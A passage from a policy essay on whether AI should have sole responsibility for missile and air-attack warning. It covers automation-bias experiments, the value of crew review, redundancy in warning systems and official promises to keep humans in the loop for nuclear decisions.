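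On this account, the error was the crew's, not the machine's. It is less clear whether the interface contributed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which could mean that the display was confusing. But in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the crew rejected the system's output, which suggests distrust. A clearer display would help with confusion, while distrust would call for different training.

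The Vincennes case supports automation because, if this account is correct, a machine working alone would have spared the airliner. A machine working alone would still have shot down the Tornado. Requiring the machine and the crew to agree before firing would also have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, because the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently had no separate evidence that could have made them disagree with the machine.

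### Following advice that is wrong

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, respond to advice about identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In some rounds, they received no advice. In the others, they then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

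Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

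Participants often had good reason to change their answers. They got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and they believed the adviser was well tested. The 23 per cent figure therefore measures how readily people defer to advice, not how often deferring makes them wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the original study who were 25 or under and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it correctly. Cadets changed to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9 per cent for the civilians. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance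 of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost the same.

These results are encouraging for human review, but they probably understate how often a crew would approve an AI's error. The researchers counted an error as automation bias only when someone changed their answer. This excluded participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI, but a warning crew in that position would approve a false alarm. Participants also identified the aircraft before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a crew that sees the AI's assessment first may find it harder to form its own view.

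The researchers also tested for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. They report that cadets and civilians failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. But judging by the number of rounds, that figure appears to include people whose first answer was already correct, so it is weak evidence that crews would dismiss true alarms.

The 2026 paper appears to be the only recent experiment of this kind with a military sample. There seems to be no comparable published trial with serving crews on a working air-defence or missile-warning system.

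### A second person at the same screen

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes her experiment on what happens when an automated aid fails to report a problem. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, such as watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the other instruments were always accurate.

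Students with the aid answered about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid made students much worse at noticing the six events it failed to report. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid.

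Skitka's second experiment tested whether another person would help, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unreported events, and pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help. Training that explained automation bias reduced wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not reduce missed events. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) later reported the comparison between individuals and pairs.

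The pairs had some disadvantages that a professional crew might avoid. Only one person pressed the buttons, and the other also had to solve multiplication problems. Both looked at the same screen. Two warning officers who share a display can catch each other's misunderstandings, as Hawaii's emergency agency now hopes, but they may both accept the same machine error. Giving the second officer a separate display would be a stronger safeguard.

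### What a crew's approval is worth

A crew adds evidence only if it approves a larger share of true alarms than of false ones. In terms of odds:

odds after the crew approves = odds before × (share of true alarms approved ÷ share of false alarms approved)

In the first Bayes example, the machine raised 0.00099 true alarms and 0.1 false alarms a year, so an alarm had about a 1 per cent chance of being true. Suppose that the crew approves every true alarm but also approves 90 per cent of the false ones. The chance that an approved alarm is true is:

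0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.09) ≈ 1.1 per cent

The crew's approval therefore changes almost nothing. The table shows how the result improves as the crew approves fewer false alarms.

| False alarms the crew approves | Approved false alarms a year | Chance that an approved alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.1% |
| 54% | 0.054 | 1.8% |
| 18% | 0.018 | 5% |
| 8% | 0.008 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.001 | 50% |

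The 54 per cent figure is the share of wrong instructions that participants followed in Skitka's second experiment. The next two figures are roughly the rates at which the civilians and cadets followed wrong AI advice. None of the three is an estimate for a real warning crew, but even at the cadets' rate, about nine in ten approved alarms would be false.

The last column can also make an overcautious crew look better than it is. Suppose a crew approves only 1 per cent of false alarms but also dismisses one true alarm in five. An approved alarm would still have about a 44 per cent chance of being true, but the system would miss about 21 attacks in 100 instead of one.

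A weak human check can also give leaders false confidence. A president who hears that an experienced crew has confirmed the machine's report may treat that as a second piece of evidence, but the confirmation adds little if the crew confirms 90 per cent of false alarms.

### What makes a check real

To check the machine independently, a crew needs access to sensor data that doesn't depend on the machine's classification. Officers had this in 1979 and 1980 through the direct feeds. But access is not enough, since Skitka's students had accurate instruments and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. A warning centre could also have crews record their own judgment before they see the machine's classification. The software could alert them to an event without showing whether it had classified the event as an attack.

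An independent check takes time. On Blair's timetable, the warning crew must report before any radar data arrive, so its first judgment can rest only on the infrared data and the crew's knowledge. Officers could label this judgment provisional and ask the crew for another when the radar data arrive. If nobody asks again, the president may receive the machine's report and the crew's first judgment but never learn that the radar data led the crew to change it.

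The crew also needs authority to disagree with the system. After the 1983 alarm, investigators examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they were trying to blame him for flaws in equipment that had been rushed into service. Other officers who learned of this might have thought it safer for themselves to confirm the next alarm. A better procedure would send the crew's dissent to commanders alongside the system's output and protect officers who gave honest reasons, even if their judgment turned out to be wrong.

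A sense of personal responsibility may help too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable checked automated systems more often and made fewer errors. But instructions meant to make pilots feel accountable made no significant difference, so those who felt accountable may already have been more careful.

Crews need practice with machines that fail, as well as with simulated attacks. Drills could include a false salvo, a missile that the system fails to show, or a sensor that contradicts the combined picture. Skitka's results suggest that instructors should explain how automation misleads people, which worked better than telling students that they must verify its instructions. The drills should run on equipment that has no connection to the live warning system, because test data led to a false warning of attack at NORAD in 1979.

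People can also contribute information the machine lacks. Petrov had an expectation of how a war would begin, and a warning officer might know about a rocket launch announced in advance. But this information can also be wrong. An officer who shared Soviet leaders' fears about that autumn's NATO exercise could have confirmed the alarm because of them. A crew's reports, like a machine's, should therefore keep political reasoning separate from sensor evidence.

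### Do better machines make worse crews?

Supporters of sole responsibility can argue that human review gets weaker as machines improve. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A very reliable warning system would also give crews little experience of its failures. If it raised one serious false alarm every ten years, an officer on a three-year posting would have about a 26 per cent chance of seeing one. If it raised one every 1,000 years, the chance would be 0.3 per cent.

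Aviation provides some support for this argument. In June 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report concerns that pilots had become too dependent on automation and were losing the skills they needed when it failed, though they add that automation has made air travel much safer overall. The cockpit's many alerts also made the situation harder to understand, so lost skill was not the only explanation for the crash.

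Some of these skills are easier to preserve in a warning crew. Crews at Buckley see real launches on every shift, so they can keep practising discrimination. The centre could ask them to assess a sample of those launches without the software's help. They would still need simulations to practise assessing a large attack or a convincing false one. The unaided assessments would take staff time, and a government trying to save money might object that the software already does the work.

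A more difficult objection, raised earlier, is that a crew may do more harm than good once the machine is accurate enough. The assumed figures show when this would happen. Suppose that a weak crew rejects only 10 per cent of false alarms and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones, and that leaders act on every alarm it approves. If *r* is the number of false alarms the machine raises each year, and a mistaken response is as bad as a failure to respond, the crew does more good than harm when:

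0.1 × *r* > 0.05 × 0.00099

Even this weak crew would be worth keeping if the machine raised more than about 0.0005 false alarms a year, or one in 2,000 years. If a mistaken response were nine times as bad as a failure to respond, removing the crew would make sense only if the machine raised fewer than about one false alarm in 18,000 years.

The calculation leaves out the time the crew takes, though commanders could receive the machine's report first, marked as unconfirmed. The calculation also uses an invented rate of attack. If attacks were ten times as frequent, the crew would stop being useful once false alarms were as rare as one in about 200 years. But by the rule from the earlier trials, showing even that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600 years without a false alarm.

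The skill-loss argument is stronger as a reason not to count a weak crew as a safeguard. If a crew approves nearly everything, a second sensor with its own display may be worth more than another officer. That would justify spending on the sensor instead of the officer, but not leaving the machine unchecked.

### Trials that could measure the human check

In a useful trial, researchers would randomly assign serving warning crews to three groups in a realistic simulator. One group would see only the machine's verdict, another would see the verdict and the sensor data together, and the third would record their own judgment from the data before seeing the verdict. The researchers would also test the machine alone on the same events. For each group, they would report how many false alarms and true alarms the crews approved, how many attacks the crews noticed that the machine had missed, and how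 long the crews took.

The false alarms should have different causes. In some, the software would misread a natural event that the sensors recorded correctly. In others, a computer would add missiles that no sensor had detected. In the rest, a faulty sensor would mislead both the software and the crew. Crews might do well when a computer adds missiles and badly when a sensor is faulty, and an average over all three causes would hide this difference.

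The researchers would have to spread the false alarms over many ordinary shifts so that crews did not expect one every few minutes. Even so, the trial could quickly distinguish a useful check from a nominal one. If crews approved 20 of 40 false alarms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true approval rate would run from about 34 to 66 per cent, well below 90 per cent. To show that crews approve fewer than 1 per cent, the researchers would need about 300 false alarms with no approvals. If each crew received three a year, 100 crews could complete that test in a year. A small warning force would need longer, and repeated tests of the same crews would provide less independent evidence.

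A second trial could test for skill loss. One group would rely on highly accurate software every day for a year, while another would regularly assess launches without it. Both groups would then face the same unexpected software failures. If the second group did much better, regular practice would be the remedy for skill loss. If both groups approved nearly every false alarm even with separate sensor data and enough time, human validation would deserve little weight in early warning.

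Fear may have contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistake, and a simulator cannot fully reproduce the fear of a real attack. Researchers could add time pressure, conflicting messages and a simulated political crisis, then measure how much performance worsened. They could also compare the results with how crews handled minor false alarms on duty. If crews did well in the simulator but poorly on duty, that would suggest they had learned to pass the test without becoming a dependable check.

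## Where redundancy has been kept and where it has been removed

STRATCOM's 2011 warning instruction includes many backups, most of which guard against the loss of a sensor, a building or a data line. Only some would help a crew discover that a report was wrong, and giving an AI sole responsibility would remove those.

### What the United States keeps

For strategic warning, STRATCOM rates its coverage by whether infrared satellites and radars can both detect a launch. According to Hayes, in 2011 there were early warning radars at Clear in Alaska and Cape Cod in Massachusetts, upgraded ones at Thule, at Beale in California and at Fylingdales in England, and an older radar called PARCS. All of them also track objects in space, and the upgraded ones supply tracks to missile defence.

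Theatre warning has a stricter satellite rule, under which a crew can report full status for an area only if two satellites observe all of it. Each station also rates its sensors, processor and communications, and takes the worst of the three as its overall rating, so a station with a broken data line cannot report that it is healthy even if its satellites are working perfectly.

On the ground, two fixed sites process the satellite data in parallel. One is the primary site and the other is the backup, though both can send out reports. If a fire closed one site, the other would continue to provide warning. But both depend on the same satellites, and they may share a software error.

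The redundancy in the communications lines has a similar limit. Each report travels over a fast line and again over a slower one built to survive an attack. A computer at the warning centre deletes the second copy when it arrives, which is sensible because that copy adds no evidence.

STRATCOM lets sensor crews report by voice when data lines fail, and it also has a plan for losing both control sites at once. The plan sets rules and deadlines for voice reports, but the government redacted the details. Hayes thinks the plan may involve "walkers", probably officers who go from desk to desk comparing what the people at each one know.

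Such failures are plausible. Hayes cites 2011 testimony from STRATCOM's commander that two burst water pipes had caused significant outages at its old headquarters and displaced staff for several days. The building had no spare cooling unit because it needed all three to keep its computers running. STRATCOM moved into a new command centre in 2018, and the next year the Missouri River flooded much of the base around it.

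Releasing a theatre report requires two actions, but one operator can perform both, and site commanders may relax the rule in a crisis. The rule protects mainly against slips. If an operator pressed the wrong button once in 1,000 tries, and each slip was independent, two slips in a row would happen about once in a million. The rule would not stop an operator who sincerely believed a false signal, because that operator would press the button twice on purpose.

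STRATCOM expects some errors to get through. A station that has sent a false report must cancel it by data message and again on a voice conference. If its equipment keeps producing errors, the station can shut off its outgoing links until someone fixes the problem. An AI with sole responsibility could not follow this procedure, because it would have no other source showing that its report was false.

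Strategic and theatre warning also share satellites and ground stations, so Hayes fears that a regional error could spread. He recalls that specialists in the 1980s expected the looser links between regional commands to keep such an error from spreading. Software could tie strategic and theatre warning together even more closely. If engineers retrained a shared detector to catch more short-range missiles, they might also change how it classified a launch that mattered for nuclear warning.

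### Volunteers and Arctic radars

In the early 1950s, American radar had gaps at low altitude. The Air Force filled some of them with the Ground Observer Corps, made up of hundreds of thousands of civilian volunteers. They watched the sky and telephoned their sightings to centres where other volunteers plotted the aircraft by hand.

The gaps existed because the Earth is curved. A radar antenna *h* metres above the ground can detect an aircraft at a height of *H* metres from a distance of roughly:

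4.12 × (√*h* + √*H*) kilometres

If a radar's antenna is 20 metres up, an aircraft at 10,000 metres comes into range about 430 km away, nearly half an hour's flight at 900 km an hour. An aircraft at 100 metres comes into range only about 60 km away, which is four minutes' flight at the same speed.

The Air Force closed the Ground Observer Corps in January 1959, as SAGE and new radars came into service. Small unattended radars covered some of the low-altitude gaps and sent their data to SAGE's computers. These radars worked at night and in cloud, when volunteers could see little. But nothing replaced the corps as a check on the radar network. Volunteers reported what they saw and heard by telephone, so a radar fault could not corrupt their reports.

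Closing the corps was still reasonable. Its reports were slow, its volunteers could easily misidentify an aircraft, and they would not have helped against ballistic missiles.

Canada and the United States later removed people from their Arctic radar sites. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of staffed radar stations built to detect Soviet bombers, began operating in 1957. In 1985 the two countries agreed to replace it with the North Warning System, and the last DEW stations closed in 1993. The newer stations are largely unattended, and technicians fly in to maintain them.

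The change saved money, and the new short-range radars improved coverage at low altitude. But the change also removed crews who could inspect the equipment and tell a distant command centre what their own screens showed. NORAD's staff relied on telephone calls to crews at missile warning sites when they dismissed the false alarms that Marsh counted. Remote monitoring can report a broken part, but it may use the same communications link as the radar data.

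Lee and Poling, defence analysts writing in about 2023, count 47 radars in the North Warning System. Higher counts presumably include radars in Alaska. The system dates from the 1980s and uses 1970s technology. It can miss bombers, cruise missiles and drones that fly too low or too far away. General VanHerck compared its shrinking coverage to a solid fence turning into a picket fence.

The main remedy is over-the-horizon radar, which bounces signals off the upper atmosphere and can track targets up to 4,000 nautical miles away. Lee and Poling reported that the Air Force was paying for four such radars but did not expect them to be fully operational until 2031. In the meantime, better software could get more information from the old radars, as Pathfinder did, but it could not detect an aircraft that stayed below their horizon.

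### Russia without warning satellites

Russia lost one of its two kinds of sensor by accident in May 2001. A fire at the control station where Petrov had once served cut contact with several early warning satellites at once. The satellites still worked, but they all depended on that one station.

Russia then failed to replace its ageing satellites fast enough, and for years it had too few to watch the American missile fields around the clock. The last of the old series had stopped working by early 2015, and Russia did not launch the first of a new series until that November.

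Russia built several new ground radars during this period. They made up for part of the loss and closed gaps that the break-up of the Soviet Union had left in Russian radar coverage. But they could not warn as early as satellites do, or provide infrared evidence to contradict a false radar track.

A country in this position must either leave radar warnings unconfirmed or accept warnings from radar alone. Barrett and colleagues suggest Russia might accept radar alone in a crisis.

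Russia got through the gap without a mistaken launch, but this is weak evidence that the gap was safe. If serious false alarms occur once every ten years on average, there is only about a 10 per cent chance of one in any given year. The gap also put the United States at risk, because an American missile crew could do nothing about a false alarm in Moscow. Hayes makes the more general point that the safety of one country's warning system depends partly on how its adversaries adjust theirs.

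### The barrier around Gaza

The attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 shows what can happen when a well-equipped army depends heavily on remote sensors. It is only an indirect guide to missile warning, because the attack came mostly over land.

Israel had completed a new barrier around Gaza in 2021, with cameras, radars, underground sensors and remotely operated machine guns. Hamas opened its attack with a large rocket barrage, used small drones to bomb observation and communications equipment, and broke through the barrier in dozens of places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

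The Israeli army published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025. Intelligence officers had believed Hamas did not want a major war and had dismissed its plan for such an attack as unrealistic. Commanders had expected warning of any large assault and had relied too much on the barrier, with too few troops behind it to stop one.

The sensors were of several kinds, but many shared towers and communications that a few drones could disable, so they did not provide several independent channels. Troops close to the fence could have seen the attack without cameras, but there were too few of them to take over when the cameras failed.

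However, people were still watching the screens, and no AI had sole responsibility. Soldiers who monitored the cameras had reported unusual Hamas training in the months before the attack, but higher-ranking officers gave their reports little weight. A more accurate detector at the fence might have added minutes of warning on the day, but it would not have changed what commanders believed about Hamas.

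### When a warning radar becomes a target

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones apparently struck a Russian early warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage. Reports of an attack on another warning radar, near Orsk, followed within days. The Armavir radar looks south, so losing it would not have stopped Russia from detecting missiles crossing the Arctic from the United States. But Russia's published nuclear policy at the time listed attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

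Damage to a radar, unlike a simple outage, could be the result of a local conflict or an enemy's attempt to blind the system before a larger attack. If developers trained a program that combines all the sensors only on recordings in which every radar worked, it might ignore the loss or assign far too much confidence to the remaining data.

STRATCOM's status ratings suggest a better approach, since they show commanders which areas have lost coverage. A fused report could similarly list the sensors that contributed to it. Commanders could then see when only one satellite had detected an attack reported as confirmed by "all available sensors".

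### Hundreds of satellites in low orbit

The Pentagon is also adding sensors. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) examines the Space Development Agency's plan to put at least 300 to 500 military satellites in low orbit. Some will detect and track missiles, and others will relay the data. The expected cost through fiscal year 2029 is nearly $35 billion.

The Space Development Agency (SDA) plans to add a second infrared network, in low orbit, to complement the existing high-orbit warning satellites. The existing satellites are few and stay in predictable positions about 22,000 miles up, which makes them attractive targets. Losing one of several hundred low-orbit satellites would matter much less. Satellites closer to the Earth may also be better at following hypersonic weapons, which are dimmer than a rocket at launch.

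But a low satellite can observe any one place for only about ten minutes, so another has to take over at least six times an hour. The ground also moves quickly through its view, which makes it harder to separate a missile from the clutter behind it. Defense Department officials told GAO that finding targets in heavy clutter is the missile-tracking satellites' most uncertain capability. SDA replies that its contractors have demonstrated software that does this for a range of targets.

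The early satellites provide limited evidence. SDA began launching demonstration models in April 2023. They could detect a missile launch only when an operator commanded them to observe, they recorded for ten minutes at a time, and the raw data took days to reach the ground. One contractor launched its satellites without onboard image-processing software, and SDA did not load it onto the first of them until March 2025.

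In September 2025, SDA began launching its next group of satellites, its first attempt at detecting missile launches without a prompt. GAO found that SDA had not finished testing the ground system before the first of these satellites went up. SDA might therefore discover some faults only after the satellites were in orbit.

The new design may also leave crews with less to check. A computer on each satellite picks out possible missiles and produces a track for each, giving its position, motion and brightness. The satellite sends these tracks to the ground almost immediately, but sends the raw images only when it has spare capacity. A computer on the ground combines tracks from several satellites to calculate the missile's position in three dimensions.

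If the satellite's computer mistakes a faint missile for clutter, the crew may have no image in which to find it, and if it reports a missile that is not there, they may have only the track to examine. A second satellite could expose either error unless its software made the same one.

Satellites from different companies could share a blind spot because, according to GAO, several contractors use the same infrared sensor and the same supplier of clutter-rejecting software. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together even though different people wrote them, and some of these contractors do not even have separate software. The overlap does have a benefit, since what SDA learns from one group of satellites can improve the next.

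In 2024, SDA gave up some redundancy by dropping seven of the 39 tracking satellites in its first operational group. It had hired Raytheon to build the seven to improve coverage of the Indo-Pacific, but Raytheon found that it had underestimated the software and asked to end the contract. SDA said the cut did not affect its planned capability because the seven were never part of the basic design. That reasoning could apply to almost any redundant equipment, since a system is supposed to work without it on an ordinary day.

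The network's satellites will also need constant replacement. Each should last about five years, so keeping 300 to 500 in orbit means launching an average of 60 to 100 a year. If the ages were evenly spread and launches stopped, the network would lose about a fifth of its original satellites every year. A future government could remove this redundancy just by not funding replacements.

### Fewer satellites in high orbit

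The Space Force had planned to put three Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) satellites in geosynchronous orbit to succeed SBIRS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the service cut one of them in its 2024 budget because of its other work in low and medium orbits. Congress agreed, although some members were concerned and asked for more information. Two more satellites will cover the polar regions.

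This cut may prove a good decision, since a large network is harder to destroy than three satellites. But the Space Force gave up a well-understood kind of satellite before any of the low-orbit satellites meant to replace it had tried to detect a launch without a prompt.

The remaining satellites are late. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) put the first launch no earlier than March 2026, because of development problems and a launch backlog. Inkstick's *Deep dive the Pentagons slow costly weapons status quo* says the first satellite was complete in January 2026, four months behind schedule. The cost of its sensor had risen by about $340 million, partly because the software was complex. Such delays make the country depend longer on SBIRS, whose first satellite in this series went up in 2011.

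The Space Force has shown more interest in variety in tracking aircraft from space. Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards* describes a plan to explore several sensing methods that would suit different weather, places and threats. If the plan succeeds, it could protect better than a larger number of identical satellites, because bad weather or jamming that defeated one method might not defeat another.

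### Automation in Golden Dome

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for AI software to track space and missile threats. The software would combine radar, video, satellite images and classified intelligence. The unit wanted alerts that could support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). It asked for results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two.

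This wording allows alerts to pass from machine to machine without a person checking them, but does not require it. An "automated workflow" might only point another sensor at a suspicious object, which would add a check. The request also includes displays that people can read, and it does not give the software final authority to decide whether the country is under attack.

Companies must show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing tools. A buyer who cared about redundancy would also ask whether the software makes different mistakes from those tools.

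Golden Dome's leaders also want automation in the missile shield. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, calls for a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior leaders see a key role for AI in the shield's command and control. Major General Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, wants to go further and replace isolated systems and decisions made at human speed with a network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

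Guetlein has said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more automated as a threat accelerates. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated. They also worry that an adversary could learn what makes the system change modes.

This arrangement, like STRATCOM's permission to drop the second button press, would weaken a check in a crisis, when people are most likely to believe a false alarm. It would be safer to require more independent evidence in a crisis, or at least no less, before telling a president about a nuclear attack.

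Speed does not solve the problem of telling hostile aircraft from friendly ones either. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite the drone that killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, in January 2024. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. They argue that the government has bought sensors and interceptors for Golden Dome but has not yet bought or tested the rules that will connect them. They also warn that relying on one company for the whole decision system would create a single point of failure.

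Golden Dome will have some protection against losing a site. In Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the task force preparing the system for service, says operators can combine sensors, interceptors and command systems from across the country. If one command post failed, another could presumably take over. But a false track could also spread further in a network where any command post can use any sensor.

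Golden Dome will have three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida. ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reports that planners would meet in late October 2026 to settle the centres' roles, including where redundancy was warranted.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the three centres will run the same software. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* quotes Guetlein as saying that he is keeping the architecture from the public to avoid helping an adversary. He reports two successful tests of command and control and expects a working capability in the summer of 2028.

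### China's growing system

China seems to be adding more kinds of warning evidence. For decades it had little ability to detect a missile attack and relied on hiding some of its weapons so it could retaliate after one. It has since launched infrared warning satellites and built large ground radars. In 2019 President Putin said Russia was helping it create an early warning system.

The Pentagon believes that China wants to be able to launch after a warning and before the attacking missiles land. If so, China is gaining a second kind of sensor, which makes any one alarm more trustworthy, but also a reason to act quickly. A false alarm would therefore be more dangerous than it was when China planned to wait for the missiles to land.

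China publishes very little about how its sensors, software and crews work together. Its satellites and radars might send separate reports to commanders, or a single program might combine their data first. Outside observers would see the same number of sensors either way.

### Why checks disappear

These governments all reduced checking as a side effect of other decisions. They usually wanted to save money or time, or believed a newer system made an older one unnecessary.

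Redundancy is hard to justify on cost because a backup rarely does anything that anyone notices. Suppose a second channel prevents a serious error once every 20 years on average. There is then a chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, that a ten-year review will find no occasion when it was needed. An auditor could accurately report that the channel had not been needed in a decade, even though it was working as its designers expected.

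Staffing adds to the cost. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person might spend about 1,700 of them on duty after leave and training, so filling one seat day and night takes about five people. A separate two-person check at four command posts would take about 40 people, most of whom would never encounter a serious false alarm. Remote posts cost even more to staff because their crews need food, heating and transport.

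The need for speed is a stronger reason to remove checks when weapons arrive within minutes, but it cannot justify removing a check that causes no delay, such as a separate radar display or a crew that keeps working after the machine's first report. A government that removes these checks is probably doing so to save money or simplify the system, even if it gives speed as the reason.

Sometimes an old system is retired before its replacement is ready. Lee and Poling describe such a gap in airborne radar. The Air Force was retiring its AWACS radar planes, but the first two replacement aircraft were not due until 2027. Planners can treat the future system as if it already provides protection, especially when both systems appear in the same budget.

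Confidence after long success may be the hardest pressure to resist. The Gaza barrier had seemed to work for nearly two years before Hamas attacked it, and an AI with ten years free of false alarms would inspire far more confidence. One safeguard would be to require anyone who wants to remove a channel to show which errors that channel could catch and what would catch them once it was gone. The Ground Observer Corps might still have closed under this rule, but somebody would have had to notice that the volunteers' telephone calls had no independent replacement.

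### Whether any country has given an AI the job

No government has publicly acknowledged giving an AI sole responsibility for detecting a missile or air attack. Armed forces keep most details of their warning software secret, so a government could have done this without outsiders knowing. American officials have described software that combines data, directs sensors and speeds up decisions, but they have not said that they would rely on its report alone to decide whether the United States was under nuclear attack.

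Among systems already in use, Israel's public rocket alerts may come closest to giving an AI sole responsibility for detecting an attack. Gopalaswamy and Dant say, without citing evidence, that a radar detection can set off a warning within seconds with no person involved. They attribute the system's success to rules that people wrote in advance and tested against thousands of real launches. If so, the warning is automated, but the detector is not necessarily a learned one, and the alerts are meant to get people to shelter, not to prompt a leader to consider nuclear retaliation.

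The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country faces 1,000 rocket attacks a year and its detector catches 99 per cent of them while raising ten false alarms. It then raises 990 true alarms and ten false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms are true. If the same detector watched for a nuclear attack that came once in 1,000 years, and still raised ten false alarms a year, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be true.

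## What laws and official promises say about detection

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises cover only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could keep such a promise and still let one machine determine whether the country was under attack. A few also cover the information that leaders receive before they decide.

### "Informing and executing"

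In written testimony to the Senate in 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains almost the same sentence.

"Informing" refers to what happens before the president decides and "executing" to what happens after. Few things could inform such a decision more than a report of incoming missiles. Cotton's testimony supports this reading, because he divides NC3 into Detect, Decide and Direct, and places radars, satellites, warning and attack assessment under Detect. The government would be breaking this promise if a machine reported an attack to the president and nobody had looked at the report.

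But one officer could satisfy the promise by approving whatever the machine reported, even without seeing the data or having a second sensor or separate software.

Cotton also didn't define "critical". STRATCOM's 2011 instruction already allowed a sensor system to release a notification by itself. Officials could reconcile the instruction with the promise by treating the system's notification as routine and the commander's later assessment as the critical action.

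In 2024, Cotton had instead described machines informing people, who would make the decisions. "Advanced systems can inform us faster and more efficiently," he told an intelligence conference, but there must always be "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The two statements are compatible if software may help inform the president while a person checks the important steps, but only the 2025 statement promises that check.

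In November 2024, Cotton assured an audience in Washington that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that takes control of the American arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames* (Warrior Maven republished an account of the event). Earlier in the film, WOPR shows NORAD's staff a simulated Soviet attack that they mistake for a real one. They do not retaliate, and they learn that the attack is false when bases that should have been destroyed answer their calls. Keeping the launch decision with people would prevent a computer from taking control of the arsenal, but not from showing them a false attack.

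Other officers have used looser language. TWZ reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want people "in or at least on the loop". An officer on the loop can stop a machine but does not have to approve its actions first. In early warning, the machine's report might reach several command centres before the officer objected.

### Does "informing" survive?

In February 2026 a senior defence official gave The Washington Post a narrower version, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The official said that Pentagon policy was still to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that nobody was considering a policy that would put "this decision" in the hands of AI.

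The official's reply drops the word "informing" and any other reference to what happens before the decision. This may mean little. The official was replying to a newspaper, probably to a question about AI and the launch decision, and the word "remains" suggests that no change was intended. A short reply to a reporter does not cancel a policy that STRATCOM's commander had given the Senate a year earlier.

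Still, the two versions would have different results. Under the 2025 wording, an official who wanted to remove the crews at the warning centres would have to explain why their work was not critical to informing the president. Under the 2026 wording, the official could correctly say that the president would still decide. In the same story, Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, made the related objection that having a person in the decision-making loop was not enough, because the question was how far AI would influence that person's decision.

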